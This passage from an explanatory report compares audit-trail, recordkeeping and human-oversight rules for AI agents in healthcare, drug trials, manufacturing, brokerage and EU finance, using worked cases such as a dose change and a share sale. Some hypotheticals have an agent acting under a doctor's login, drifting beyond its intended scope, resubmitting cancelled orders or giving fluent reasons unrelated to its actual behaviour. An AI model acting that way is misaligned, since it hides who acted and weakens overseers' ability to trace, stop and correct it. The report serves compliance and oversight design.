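If Dr Lee's patient were in a drug trial and the dose went into the sponsor's database, the original 25 mg entry would have to remain readable after the change to 50 mg. Overwriting the field would breach the clause even if a separate log noted that an edit took place at 09:14. Reversing the change would add a third entry and leave both earlier ones readable. The computer must also generate the trail independently of the operator, so an agent's own summary of its changes would not meet this requirement.

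Buta, in a blog post for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls this one of the most under-implemented requirements in regulated computer systems. Many teams log who changed what, with a timestamp, and assume that is enough. Buta argues that the word "secure" and the phrase about not obscuring earlier information account for most of what the rule requires.

The neighbouring paragraphs of Part 11 limit system access to "authorized individuals" and require checks that only such individuals can alter a record, but an agent is not an individual. The sponsor could instead treat the agent as part of the computer system, with a named person responsible for it, which seems a more natural fit. The sponsor must then validate the system for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance", which is hard to demonstrate for a language model that may answer the same input differently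 each time.

For clinical trials, the third revision of ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), which ICH adopted in January 2025, calls for more logging than its definition of an audit trail covers. Whoever is responsible for a system with the more critical trial data should check that it also logs account creation, changes to roles and permissions, and user access. The system should also record workflow actions, such as approvals, even when they change no data field.

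E6(R3) tells organisations not to disable audit trails, and to modify them only in rare circumstances, such as when someone has entered a participant's personal information by mistake. Even then, they must log and justify the change. The guideline also says times should be unambiguous and suggests using coordinated universal time, which helps when an agent, its model and the trial database run in different countries. A mature draft of a European annex on computerised systems in trials is expected in late 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's June 2026 minutes (EMA, 2026).

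Drug factories in the EU follow the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), whose Annex 11 covers computerised systems. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency and PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates, published a much longer draft revision of the annex in July 2025. Under the draft, the audit trail would have to record unambiguously who made a change, the user's role, the old and new values, and the date and time, with the time zone where applicable. The system would have to record each entry when the event occurs, not at the end of a process. Nobody could edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in manufacturing could switch it off, and doing so would create an entry.

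The draft closely follows the way people work. It requires a log of "all manual user interactions", but an agent that changes a setting through a software interface has arguably made none. It also requires the system to prompt the user for a reason whenever a value changes. A language model will always supply a fluent reason, but that reason may have little to do with what produced the change. Somebody can later question the reason a person gave, but an agent's reason is better treated as one more output to check.

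Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. Until a final version takes effect, factories work under the 2011 text.

The four sets of rules differ considerably in what a record of the dose change would have to contain.

| Rule | Who | When | Old value | Reason |
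|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA audit controls | Not listed; unique user identification is a separate duty | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 21 CFR Part 11, 11.10(e) | Implied by "operator entries" | Required | Must not be obscured | Not listed |
| ICH E6(R3) | Required | Required | Required | Where applicable |
| Draft GMP Annex 11 | Required, with role | Required, with time zone where applicable | Required | Required |

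### Why the dose changed

Audit rules cover the clinical decision least. HIPAA's audit-control standard and Part 11's audit-trail clause do not address the reasoning behind a prescription. Doctors ordinarily record that reasoning in their notes, under medical-record law and professional standards. If an agent writes both the notes and the order, the explanation comes from the same source as the order it explains. More useful evidence would be the measurements the agent read, the dosing protocol in its instructions, the model version, and the name of whoever accepted the result.

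The most direct regulatory text on AI decisions in this area is PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, which is written for manufacturers and went out for consultation with the Annex 11 draft. It covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, manufacturers testing such a model should record which features of the data contributed to a decision and, where applicable, log the model's confidence in each result. These records explain how the model behaved in testing, but the draft does not require the same explanation of every decision in live operation.

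For live operation, the draft focuses on human operators. If the manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the decision it feeds into, the description of the model's intended use should state the operator's responsibility. The manufacturer should monitor the operator's performance like any other manual process and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, this may mean checking every output.

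The draft covers only models that return identical outputs for identical inputs. It says that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications, which would rule out agents built on them. In non-critical work, qualified staff would remain responsible for checking that the outputs suit their purpose. The European Commission's *Stakeholders consultation EudraLex Volume 4 Good Manufacturing Practice guidelines* presented the three draft documents as support for innovation, but many respondents evidently found the exclusion difficult to reconcile with that aim. According to Paris, they wanted an approach based on risk and controls instead of a categorical ban.

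The final Annex 22 may not keep the draft's exclusion of generative AI. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026) asked experts in the summer which guardrails might make generative AI acceptable. In February, EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments and expected to have a final annex by the end of the year, but the June minutes moved the expected publication to early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, when the consultant Sachin Bhandari described a relevant case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

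Bhandari's client, a European drug company, had an AI tool that read reports of deviations (departures from approved procedure) and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared several months of results by site and found that one site's deviations had all been rated medium or low. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The model gave low scores to events whose reports lacked words such as "sterile", and some of those events should have been high.

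This account comes from a single consultant and gives no counts, and the tool proposed classifications but did not act on them. It is still relevant to what a hospital should store about an agent's decisions. The approvals were genuine, and a complete record of them would have shown nothing wrong. The reviewers found the fault because they could compare the classifications across sites. To do the same for Dr Lee's agent, a hospital would need to be able to retrieve every dose the agent had changed, along with the ward, protocol and model version, without reading several hundred transcripts.

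### Recording an agent's act in FHIR

Hospital systems already have a standard way to store much of this. HL7, a standards body for health data, publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging small structured documents called resources. FHIR represents a prescription as a MedicationRequest and a doctor as a Practitioner, and it can represent software as a Device.

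FHIR has two resources for describing actions on other resources, AuditEvent and Provenance. The system that receives a request usually writes an AuditEvent, which records that something happened, including a read or a refused attempt. The application that changes a record usually writes a Provenance resource, which describes where that version of the record came from. When an agent only reads a chart, the hospital should get an AuditEvent but normally no Provenance resource.

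The main fields for Dr Lee's patient could look like this. FHIR uses "agent" for any human or software participant in an event, so both Dr Lee and the AI agent can appear as agents.

| Content | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Changed record | `entity.what`: MedicationRequest/88/_history/2 | `target`: MedicationRequest/88/_history/2 |
| Version before the change | Usually absent | `entity.role`: revision; `entity.what`: MedicationRequest/88/_history/1 |
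| AI agent | `agent.who`: Device/dosing-agent-7; `requestor`: true | `agent.who`: Device/dosing-agent-7 |
| Clinician | Second `agent.who`: Practitioner/lee; `requestor`: false | `agent.onBehalfOf`: Practitioner/lee |
| Type of action | `action`: U (update) | `activity`: UPDATE |
| Time of the entry | `recorded`: 2026-12-01T09:14:05Z | `recorded`: 2026-12-01T09:14:05Z |
| System reporting the event | `source.observer`: Device/hospital-record | No equivalent |

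The AuditEvent lists the participants, and its `requestor` field marks the one that initiated the event. Here that is the AI agent, which chose to change the dose during a run. If Dr Lee had typed an instruction to raise this patient's dose to 50 mg, she would be the better choice for `requestor`. The Provenance resource has a dedicated field, `onBehalfOf`, for the person the agent was acting for. The AuditEvent comes from the hospital's system and the Provenance resource from the application that made the change, so an investigator can compare the two accounts. Any mismatch would be worth investigating.

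Neither resource contains the figure 25 mg. The Provenance entry points to version 1 of the prescription, which does contain it, but FHIR does not require every server to keep old versions. If a server keeps only the latest one, the hospital has lost the dose it would need to restore. The `onBehalfOf` field is also limited, because the application supplies its value and can name Dr Lee without proving that she delegated anything.

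### An order placed under a doctor's login

Suppose now that the hospital's agent has no account of its own and works through Dr Lee's open session, as a browser-controlling agent can. At 09:14, the agent places a new order for 50 mg of metoprolol. The hospital's system records the drug, dose and time correctly but wrongly records that Dr Lee placed the order.

| Rule | Does the record satisfy it? |
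|---|---|
| HIPAA audit controls | Yes, on the wording: the system recorded the activity |
| HIPAA unique user identification | No, in substance: Dr Lee has a unique name, but it no longer shows who acted |
| HIPAA access rights | Only if the hospital separately granted rights to the agent as a software program |
| HIPAA authentication | No: the system verified Dr Lee, and the agent then used her access |
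| Part 11 audit trail, if the order is in a sponsor's trial database | Largely: the entry has a reliable time, and there was no earlier order to obscure |
| Part 11 checks on authorised individuals, in the same database | Doubtful: the checks passed Dr Lee, who did not enter the order |
| ICH E6(R3), for the same trial data | No: the trail is wrong about who made the entry |
| Draft Annex 11, if an agent did the same in a drug factory | No: the trail does not unambiguously capture the user |

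The system records the same entry whether Dr Lee reads the order on the screen and submits it herself or the agent picks the drug and dose alone after she has left the ward. This is the strongest reason to call the entry a failure of identification, whatever one calls the agent. The hospital could object that the agent is merely her tool, like dictation software, which nobody expects to have its own login and which leaves the order hers. That comparison works only if she reads the order and submits it herself. "Dr Lee placed the order" is then true, though it omits that an agent drafted it. How much her electronic signature proves about the care she took is a separate question.

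HHS makes a similar point about unattended computers in its 2025 proposal. If a user walks away without logging off, an intruder's activity appears to come from an authorised user, which makes any later investigation harder. An investigator has the same problem with Dr Lee's agent, even though it is not an intruder.

Part 11 requires policies that hold people accountable for actions under their electronic signatures, so Dr Lee could have to answer for orders she never saw if the agent placed them through their shared login. Part 11 also requires controls to stop signers from readily disowning signed records. The shared login weakens those controls, because once everyone knows that an agent uses it, she can plausibly disown any order, including those she placed herself.

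The harness's conversation log may contain evidence, missing from the hospital's record, that the agent placed an order. If the log contains a tool call for 50 mg of metoprolol at 09:14:05, and the hospital's entry has the same time to the second, the agent very probably placed the order. This comparison requires reliable timestamps in both records, which the agent's log may lack. If the agent works by clicking through screens, its log may also list mouse positions instead of a structured order. If the hospital does confirm that the agent placed the order, it should add a new entry attributing the order to the agent and leave the original entry unchanged.

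Giving the agent its own account avoids most of this. The agent's credentials could also identify Dr Lee, so the hospital's system could record both names in the FHIR entries. Under Dr Lee's login, the agent can do everything she can, including prescribe opioids. The hospital could give the separate account fewer rights, for example by letting the agent draft orders but not submit them.

Giving the agent its own account helps most when the hospital has to undo a batch of orders. Suppose the hospital discovers after a month that the agent misread one ward's heart-rate data. If the agent has a separate account, a pharmacist can list every order it placed on that ward and check each patient. If it shares Dr Lee's login, its orders are mixed with hers, and stopping all of them would take some patients off drugs she had prescribed correctly.

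## Books and records in financial firms

Financial regulators require a firm to make certain records of its business, including orders, keep them for a fixed time and hand them over when an inspector asks. The duty belongs to the firm, so it applies whether a clerk, a trading program or an AI agent did the work.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes recordkeeping rules for brokerage firms, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator, supervises the firms day to day. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a July panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology vendors thought existing duties generally applied whether a person or an AI system had performed the task. At the time, neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specifically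 for AI.

Suppose a US brokerage firm runs an agent that answers clients, updates their details, drafts advice and enters orders. The firm sells 200 shares for one client, Mrs Ortiz.

### The records a US broker must make and keep

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make. The list begins with blotters, which are itemised daily records of purchases, sales, receipts and deliveries (Code of Federal Regulations, 2002). It also includes ledgers, a memorandum of each order, and an account record with the client's details. Rule 17a-4 sets how long a firm must keep these records and other documents, such as letters and contracts. The periods below come from eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*.

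| Record | Minimum period | Example from the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Blotters and ledgers | Six years | The sale of 200 shares and the cash received |
| Order memoranda | Three years | The instruction to sell, with its terms and times |
| Business communications received and sent, with any approvals | Three years | The email telling Mrs Ortiz about the sale |
| Evidence of discretionary authority over an account | Three years | Her written permission for the firm to trade without asking |
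| Account record information | Six years from the account's closing or from when the firm collected, replaced or updated the information, whichever is earlier | Her address and investment objectives |
| Compliance and supervisory manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them | The procedures for supervising the agent |

Neither rule lists tool calls, prompts or model versions. When the agent sells the shares, the firm's order system would normally create the memorandum and its ledger would show the result, so the agent's conversation log is an additional account of the same event. The log matters more if it holds the only copy of a record the rules require, such as a client's instruction sent by chat.

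The address dispute at the bank would be easier to settle at a US broker. Rule 17a-3 requires a firm that changes a client's address to notify the client at the old address within 30 days, which gives the client a chance to object while the mistake is a few weeks old. If the firm's agent overwrites the old address and keeps no history, the firm can't send that notice.

The rule on order memoranda fits AI agents less well. The memorandum must identify any person, other than the representative responsible for the account, who entered the order on the client's behalf. An agent is not a person, and the rule makes no provision for recording one. A careful firm would record both the agent and the employee responsible for it, although the rule's wording does not require this.

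Many firms will use agents from a vendor that also stores the transcripts. If those transcripts contain required records, Rule 17a-4 treats the vendor like any other outside record-keeper. The vendor must give the SEC a written undertaking that the records belong to the broker and that it will allow them to be inspected. The vendor can give a less demanding undertaking if the broker can access the records without its help. In either case, the broker remains responsible for the records, even if the vendor deletes sessions after 30 days.

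### Unalterable storage or a history of changes

For many years, brokers that kept records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, often called WORM (write once, read many). SEC amendments published in the Federal Register (2022) added an alternative based on an audit trail. The commission explained in its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) that the alternative was meant to reflect two decades of advances in record-keeping technology.

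Paragraph (f)(2) of Rule 17a-4 now lets a firm choose between them. A firm that chooses the audit trail must keep, for the record's whole retention period:

- all modifications to the record and deletions of any part of it
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted it
- "if applicable", the identity of the individual who did so
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original

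Suppose an agent writes an order memorandum for 200 shares at 10:02, changes the figure to 2,000 at 10:05 and deletes the memorandum at 10:09. In WORM storage, the original memorandum stays unchanged, the amended version is saved as a separate file, and the deletion fails. With an audit trail, the memorandum may disappear from the live database, but an employee can use the logged entries to reconstruct the 2,000-share version and then the original.

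The audit-trail option is close to explicit state with an event log, so the firm can reconstruct an earlier version of a record. Software can also correct a record by writing back the old value from the trail. A transcript in WORM storage is harder to tamper with, but the figure 200 may appear only in the middle of a long exchange. The rule also requires firms to organise the information needed to locate each record, and a folder of transcripts with no index would not meet that requirement.

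Restoring a record does not reverse the transaction it describes. The employee can recover the memorandum for 200 shares, but if the market has already executed an order for 2,000, Mrs Ortiz has still sold 2,000 shares. Both forms of storage will also preserve a wrong figure if the agent entered one at the start.

Read literally, the words "if applicable" would let a firm keep a compliant trail that shows when a record was deleted but not which of the firm's agents deleted it. The words make sense for changes that software makes automatically, where there is no individual to name. The European rules on algorithmic trading are stricter on this point.

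Rule 17a-4 lets a firm regenerate one kind of document on request instead of storing it. These are the reports a firm produces when it reviews client accounts for unusual activity, which it must otherwise keep for eighteen months. If the firm's computer system has changed so much that it can no longer reproduce a report, it must supply the parameters it originally used. This works for a fixed query over stored data, but it would be risky for a report written by a language model, which may come out differently the next time. Researchers have measured this problem by replaying the runs of financial agents.

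### FINRA's statements on agents

FINRA publishes an annual oversight report on what its staff have seen at member firms. The 2026 edition came out on 9 December 2025 and was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant chapter, FINRA's *GenAI*, describes how agents may act without a person validating the step, or beyond what the user intended or was entitled to authorise. It also describes how their reasoning over many steps can make an outcome hard to trace or explain.

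FINRA Rule 3110 already requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for their business, and FINRA did not add new rules for agents. In the chapter, FINRA suggests that firms might consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it says monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. Ignoring that passage does not by itself break a FINRA rule, but a firm that keeps neither record might struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable.

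FINRA's chapter does not mention reversing an agent's actions, but law firms have sometimes read more into the report. For example, Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* sensibly advises that if an AI system responds to a security threat by itself, the firm must ensure that its actions are "logged, supervised, and reversible".

FINRA was more specific a year later, in the 2027 edition of its oversight report, published on 7 December 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of the previous year. FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound earlier errors, and that limited auditability can make the risks worse. Its suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear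 authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

Mrs Ortiz's broker would go against that last suggestion on both trading and account changes, since its agent enters orders and updates addresses. Some of the industry's own plans would too. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, who leads FINRA's regulatory operations, had listed trade execution agents among the types that member firms were beginning to explore. The post carried a disclaimer that it created no new requirements. The 2027 suggestions are examples of practice, not a ban, but a firm that gives its agent trading access should now expect an examiner to ask why.

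### Whether prompts and outputs are records

Lawyers disagree about how much of an agent's own text a broker has to keep, mostly over one clause of Rule 17a-4 that the SEC wrote for letters and memos. The clause covers originals of communications received and copies of communications sent, "including inter-office memoranda and communications", if they relate to the firm's "business as such".

The argument for keeping extensive records starts with the breadth of that wording, which has no exception for machine-written text and covers messages that never leave the firm. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) says that AI outputs, including a chatbot's, may be communications that a firm has to review and retain. If an employee used to email a colleague for a summary of Mrs Ortiz's holdings and now asks an agent, the firm has replaced one internal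 communication with another, and it would be odd to leave the request out of the record because software now answers it.

On the other side, a communication normally needs a recipient. Asking an agent to shorten a paragraph is more like using a spell-checker or a search engine, and brokers have never archived every search. Outside the communications clause, the rules mostly concern finished records, such as the order memorandum, rather than the working papers behind them. An agent can produce hundreds of intermediate outputs in one task, and keeping them all for three years would cost money, create more personal data to protect and make the important records harder to find.

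Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *AI compliance*, a podcast from the law firm Reed Smith. Craparo says that whether an AI output is a record depends on how it is used. An output that serves as evidence of a compliance process may well be a record, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. She adds that communications are difficult because firms keep messages on a topic even when they aren't the final word on it. Diana thinks it would be hard to justify not capturing what a chatbot tells customers, but he finds the argument for capturing internal tools' output much weaker.

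In the same discussion, Diana says most firms are accepting more risk than usual while the question stays open, because their legal teams don't want to obstruct AI. Some keep exchanges with Microsoft's Copilot assistant inside Microsoft 365 for longer than normal without moving them to a WORM archive, so that they at least have the text. These firms may still face a charge of improper storage, because a text that turns out to be a required record must be kept in a system that meets paragraph (f) from the start.

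Messages between agents are even harder to classify. Suppose a research agent at the broker sends an order agent a message saying that Mrs Ortiz wants to sell 200 shares. The firm would have to keep that message if two employees had exchanged it. But the two agents may be the same model called twice by one harness, in which case the message resembles a value passed between parts of a program, which firms don't archive.

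The content of a message between agents is a better test of whether to keep it than the kind of sender. Rule 17a-3 requires a memorandum of any instruction to buy or sell, executed or not, so the firm must preserve the instruction somewhere whether or not the agents "communicated". If the order system records the instruction fully, losing the agents' exchange does little damage to the books. Approvals should be preserved in the same way, but one agent's request that another reformat a table need not be. The kind of sender also stops mattering when a message enters or leaves the firm. If Mrs Ortiz's own agent writes to the broker's agent, the broker has received a communication from a client.

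### Five drafts of advice to one client

Mrs Ortiz asks whether she should move her savings from a bond fund into shares. The broker's agent drafts its advice and discards it. It sends a second draft to a checking agent, which reports that the costs are missing. The broker's agent discards a third draft and shows a fourth to a human supervisor, who rejects it because the risk warning is too weak. The supervisor approves the fifth draft, and the broker's agent emails it to Mrs Ortiz.

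| Reading of the rules | Versions the firm must retain |
|---|---|
| Only finished business records count | 5, with the supervisor's approval |
| Internal communications count if they reach a person | 4 and 5, with the supervisor's replies |
| Messages between agents count as well | 2, 4 and 5, with the checking agent's objection |
| Every AI output about the firm's business counts | All five |

Nobody disputes that the firm has to keep version 5. The clause covers copies of communications sent "and any approvals thereof", so the firm also has to keep the approval, and it should be able to link that approval to version 5 and not to the rejected version.

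The reading that keeps versions 4 and 5 fits the text best. Covering only finished records would ignore the words about inter-office communications, and the supervisor received version 4. Keeping every version would include versions 1 and 3, which went to nobody. Whether version 2 must be kept depends on the unsettled question about agents. A cautious firm would keep it, since the checking agent's objection may also be the firm's evidence that it checked the advice.

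The audit-trail option requires a history of all modifications, but only for a record that the firm already has to preserve. Versions 1 and 3 were never such records, so they aren't earlier states of one, and the option doesn't cover them. The answer would change if the agent had written its drafts over an existing letter of advice in Mrs Ortiz's file, because that letter was already a record. The rule now in force also refers only to re-creating the original record. Forvis Mazars' *Know Your Obligations for Preserving and Providing Records* (August 2022) described a trail that would permit re-creation of interim versions too, but it was written before the SEC published its final amendments.

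A firm that keeps the agent's whole conversation log doesn't have to decide which drafts to keep, provided compaction hasn't removed any from the stored copy. If the firm deletes logs after six months, it must keep version 5 somewhere else for the rest of the three-year retention period. A firm that keeps only the required records may regret losing version 3 when Mrs Ortiz complains, since that draft might show whether the agent had included a stronger warning and then removed it.

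### Model-risk guidance for American banks

Banks have separate guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the main document, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its own risk management.

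The guidance can cover only part of a workflow. If a lending agent calls a conventional statistical model to score an applicant, the guidance applies to the scoring model but not to the agent that chose what to send it and how to use the score. This distinction matters less in practice than it sounds, because the guidance is not binding even on the models it covers. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

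In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) observed that by September the agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general were urging Congress to take the opposite approach.

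The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November. The OCC uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider the consequences of failure before technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. One of the framework's sixteen components is documentation and auditability, and another covers the bank's ability to contain and recover from an agent's failures. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner can therefore ask how a bank would trace and correct an agent's payments, but the framework doesn't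 require the bank to keep any particular log.

### Trading algorithms in the EU

European law has regulated autonomous trading software since 2018 under the revised Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). The directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. This includes a language-model agent that decides when to sell, but not one that only passes on an order whose terms a person has fixed.

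Under MiFID II, firms that use high-frequency techniques must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancellations, executed orders and quotations, for five years. An agent that takes several seconds to choose each trade will rarely count as high-frequency, which also depends on fast infrastructure and large numbers of messages. Its firm must still keep the relevant data on all orders and transactions for five years under MiFIR, the accompanying regulation.

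Timestamps from different systems can reliably show the order of events only if the systems' clocks agree. The technical standard that took effect with MiFID II allowed a high-frequency trader's clock to differ from coordinated universal time by at most 100 microseconds. The limit was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by voice. A 2024 reform moved the clock duty into MiFIR and extended it to more kinds of firm. These limits apply to the order records, not to the agent's conversation log. If the harness timestamps its log entries only to the nearest second, or not at all, an investigator may be unable to tell which tool call produced which order, even with a perfect sequence of orders.

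Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, the detailed standard for algorithmic trading firms, requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order it sends to a trading venue, together with the trader, desk or client. The firm must also record every material change to its trading software, including when it was made, what changed, who made it and who approved it. A new underlying model or rewritten instructions could change an agent's trading as much as new code would, so a firm should log those changes in the same way.

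The same regulation requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. If an agent misreads a price and submits forty buy orders, and twenty-five execute before anyone notices, the kill function can cancel only the remaining fifteen. The firm still owns the shares it bought and can only sell them at the current price. The agent may also resubmit the cancelled orders, so the firm has to cut off the agent's access as well, which is the purpose of the shutdown authority that FINRA suggests.

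### DORA's logging and restoration duties

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, investment firms, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers all their information systems, so the European bank with the customer service agent must follow it for that agent even if the agent is not high-risk under the AI Act. If the agent is high-risk, the bank must also keep the logs required by the AI Act with its other financial documentation.

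DORA's technical standard on risk management, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774, requires financial firms to decide which events to log, how much detail to record and how long to keep the logs. They must log events related to access and identity, system changes, system operations and network traffic. They must also synchronise their clocks to a reliable source, detect logging failures and protect logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access. Article 12 of the AI Act does not require this protection, although vendors claim it does.

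The purpose of the DORA standard is to keep systems secure and running. It sets no fixed retention period and does not list the fields to record for a business transaction. A DORA log might show that the agent's account logged in and wrote to the customer database at 14:20, while only the database's own history shows the address changing from A to B. The bank would need to join the two records, which is easy if both contain the same session identifier.

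DORA goes further than the other financial rules on restoration. Firms must have backup policies that specify which data they copy and how often, and documented procedures for restoring it. They must test both periodically. When a firm restores backups using its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original ones. After an incident, the firm must check and reconcile its data, including data it reconstructs from outside parties, so that the data is consistent across its systems.

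Whether a wrong address counts as an incident under DORA is debatable. The definition covers unplanned events that compromise the security of systems and harm the integrity or availability of data, among other things. An agent that uses valid credentials to write a wrong value has arguably harmed integrity without compromising security in the ordinary sense. The case for calling it an incident is much stronger if the agent corrupts ten thousand customer records overnight.

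Even then, restoring last night's backup could do harm. It would bring back the ten thousand old addresses but erase every genuine change that customers and staff had made since, and a payment agent working from the restored data might pay the same refund twice. DORA's reconciliation duty is aimed at such discrepancies. To meet it, the bank needs a record of what happened after the backup, stored where the restoration won't overwrite it.

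## Evidence that a human oversaw the agent

Many rules rely on a person to catch an agent's mistakes, but "human oversight" can mean an ability, an act or a record. A person can oversee an agent if they have the authority, information, tools and time to stop or change what it does. They perform an act of oversight when they examine a particular action and decide on it. A record of oversight is the stored evidence of that act.

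Suppose a bank's lending agent proposes to refuse a loan. A loan officer who can open the file and reject the proposal can oversee the agent, even if she never does. If she reads the file and phones a colleague to stop the refusal, she has overseen the agent but may leave no record. If she clicks "approve" without opening the file, the bank has a record of a check she never made.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

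Article 14 mostly concerns people's ability to oversee a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that they can do this effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

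Article 14 also covers the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The loan officer disregards a proposed refusal if she ignores it and assesses the application herself. She overrides it if she grants the loan instead. She reverses a refusal if she reopens an application the agent has already refused. If the agent sends refusal letters without waiting for her, she can only reverse its refusals.

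*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, flags a system unless overseers can separately disregard, override and reverse its output, each quickly enough to matter. The Act is less strict because it joins these verbs with "or" and requires only what is appropriate and proportionate. The stricter test still suits agents, since a bank may have a good "reject" button but no procedure for withdrawing a letter that an agent has already sent.

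Article 26(2), as worded on the European Commission's page, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists missing documentation of human oversight among deployers' common gaps. A document naming the loan officer would not prove much if her account could not stop the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests picking a real action and testing whether the named person can see the evidence, reject the action, narrow it, stop it and, where the organisation claims this is possible, reverse the result. Even a large number of logged approvals would not show that the person can do these things.

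Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act requires people to verify every result, and for this use Article 12(3)(d) also requires the log to identify those people. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system could not have met that requirement, because it identified the customer organisation but not the individual user. Identifying individual users would have meant rebuilding the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

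For the lending agent, neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) requires a record of each human decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that keeping a log is a separate duty from the human oversight required by Article 14. For example, a bank could keep perfect logs of an agent without anyone being able to stop it.

### Signatures, supervisory reviews and automated decisions

Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records, requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another one. If Dr Lee signs the dose change in a trial database, the sponsor can show that she approved 50 mg at 09:14, but the signature doesn't show whether she studied the heart-rate data first.

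Securities firms must carry out reviews and keep evidence of them. For letters and internal messages, Smarsh's *FINRA Rule 3110.07* explains that the evidence must identify the reviewer, the item, the date and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue. Opening a message is not enough to count as reviewing it. For transactions, CertFuel's *Supervisory Review of Representative Correspondence and Activity*, a study guide for licensing exams, notes that a firm may use a reasonably designed risk-based system instead of reviewing every transaction in detail. Mrs Ortiz's broker could therefore have a supervisor study the agent's riskiest trades closely instead of clicking through all of them.

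Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

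A bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply to its loan refusals because an officer approves each one, so they are not "solely" automated. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, this argument holds only if the officer's involvement is more than a token gesture. The officer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

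Courts have also examined whether human involvement was more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber pointed to reviews by its staff, but the court found that the company had not shown these to be much more than a symbolic act.

Later that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. An agent's recommendation could also count as an automated decision if officers nearly always follow it. But the judgment concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it does not settle whether the same rule applies to an agent inside the bank.

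| Rule | Ability to oversee | Act of oversight | Record of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Required through the system's design | Not required for each output | Not listed |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Required through staffing, training and authority | Not required for each output | Not listed |
| AI Act, Articles 14(5) and 12(3)(d), for remote biometric identification | Competence, training and authority | Two people normally verify each match | Identity of the verifiers |
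| Part 11 signatures | Only authorised people may sign | Signing | Name, date and time, meaning |
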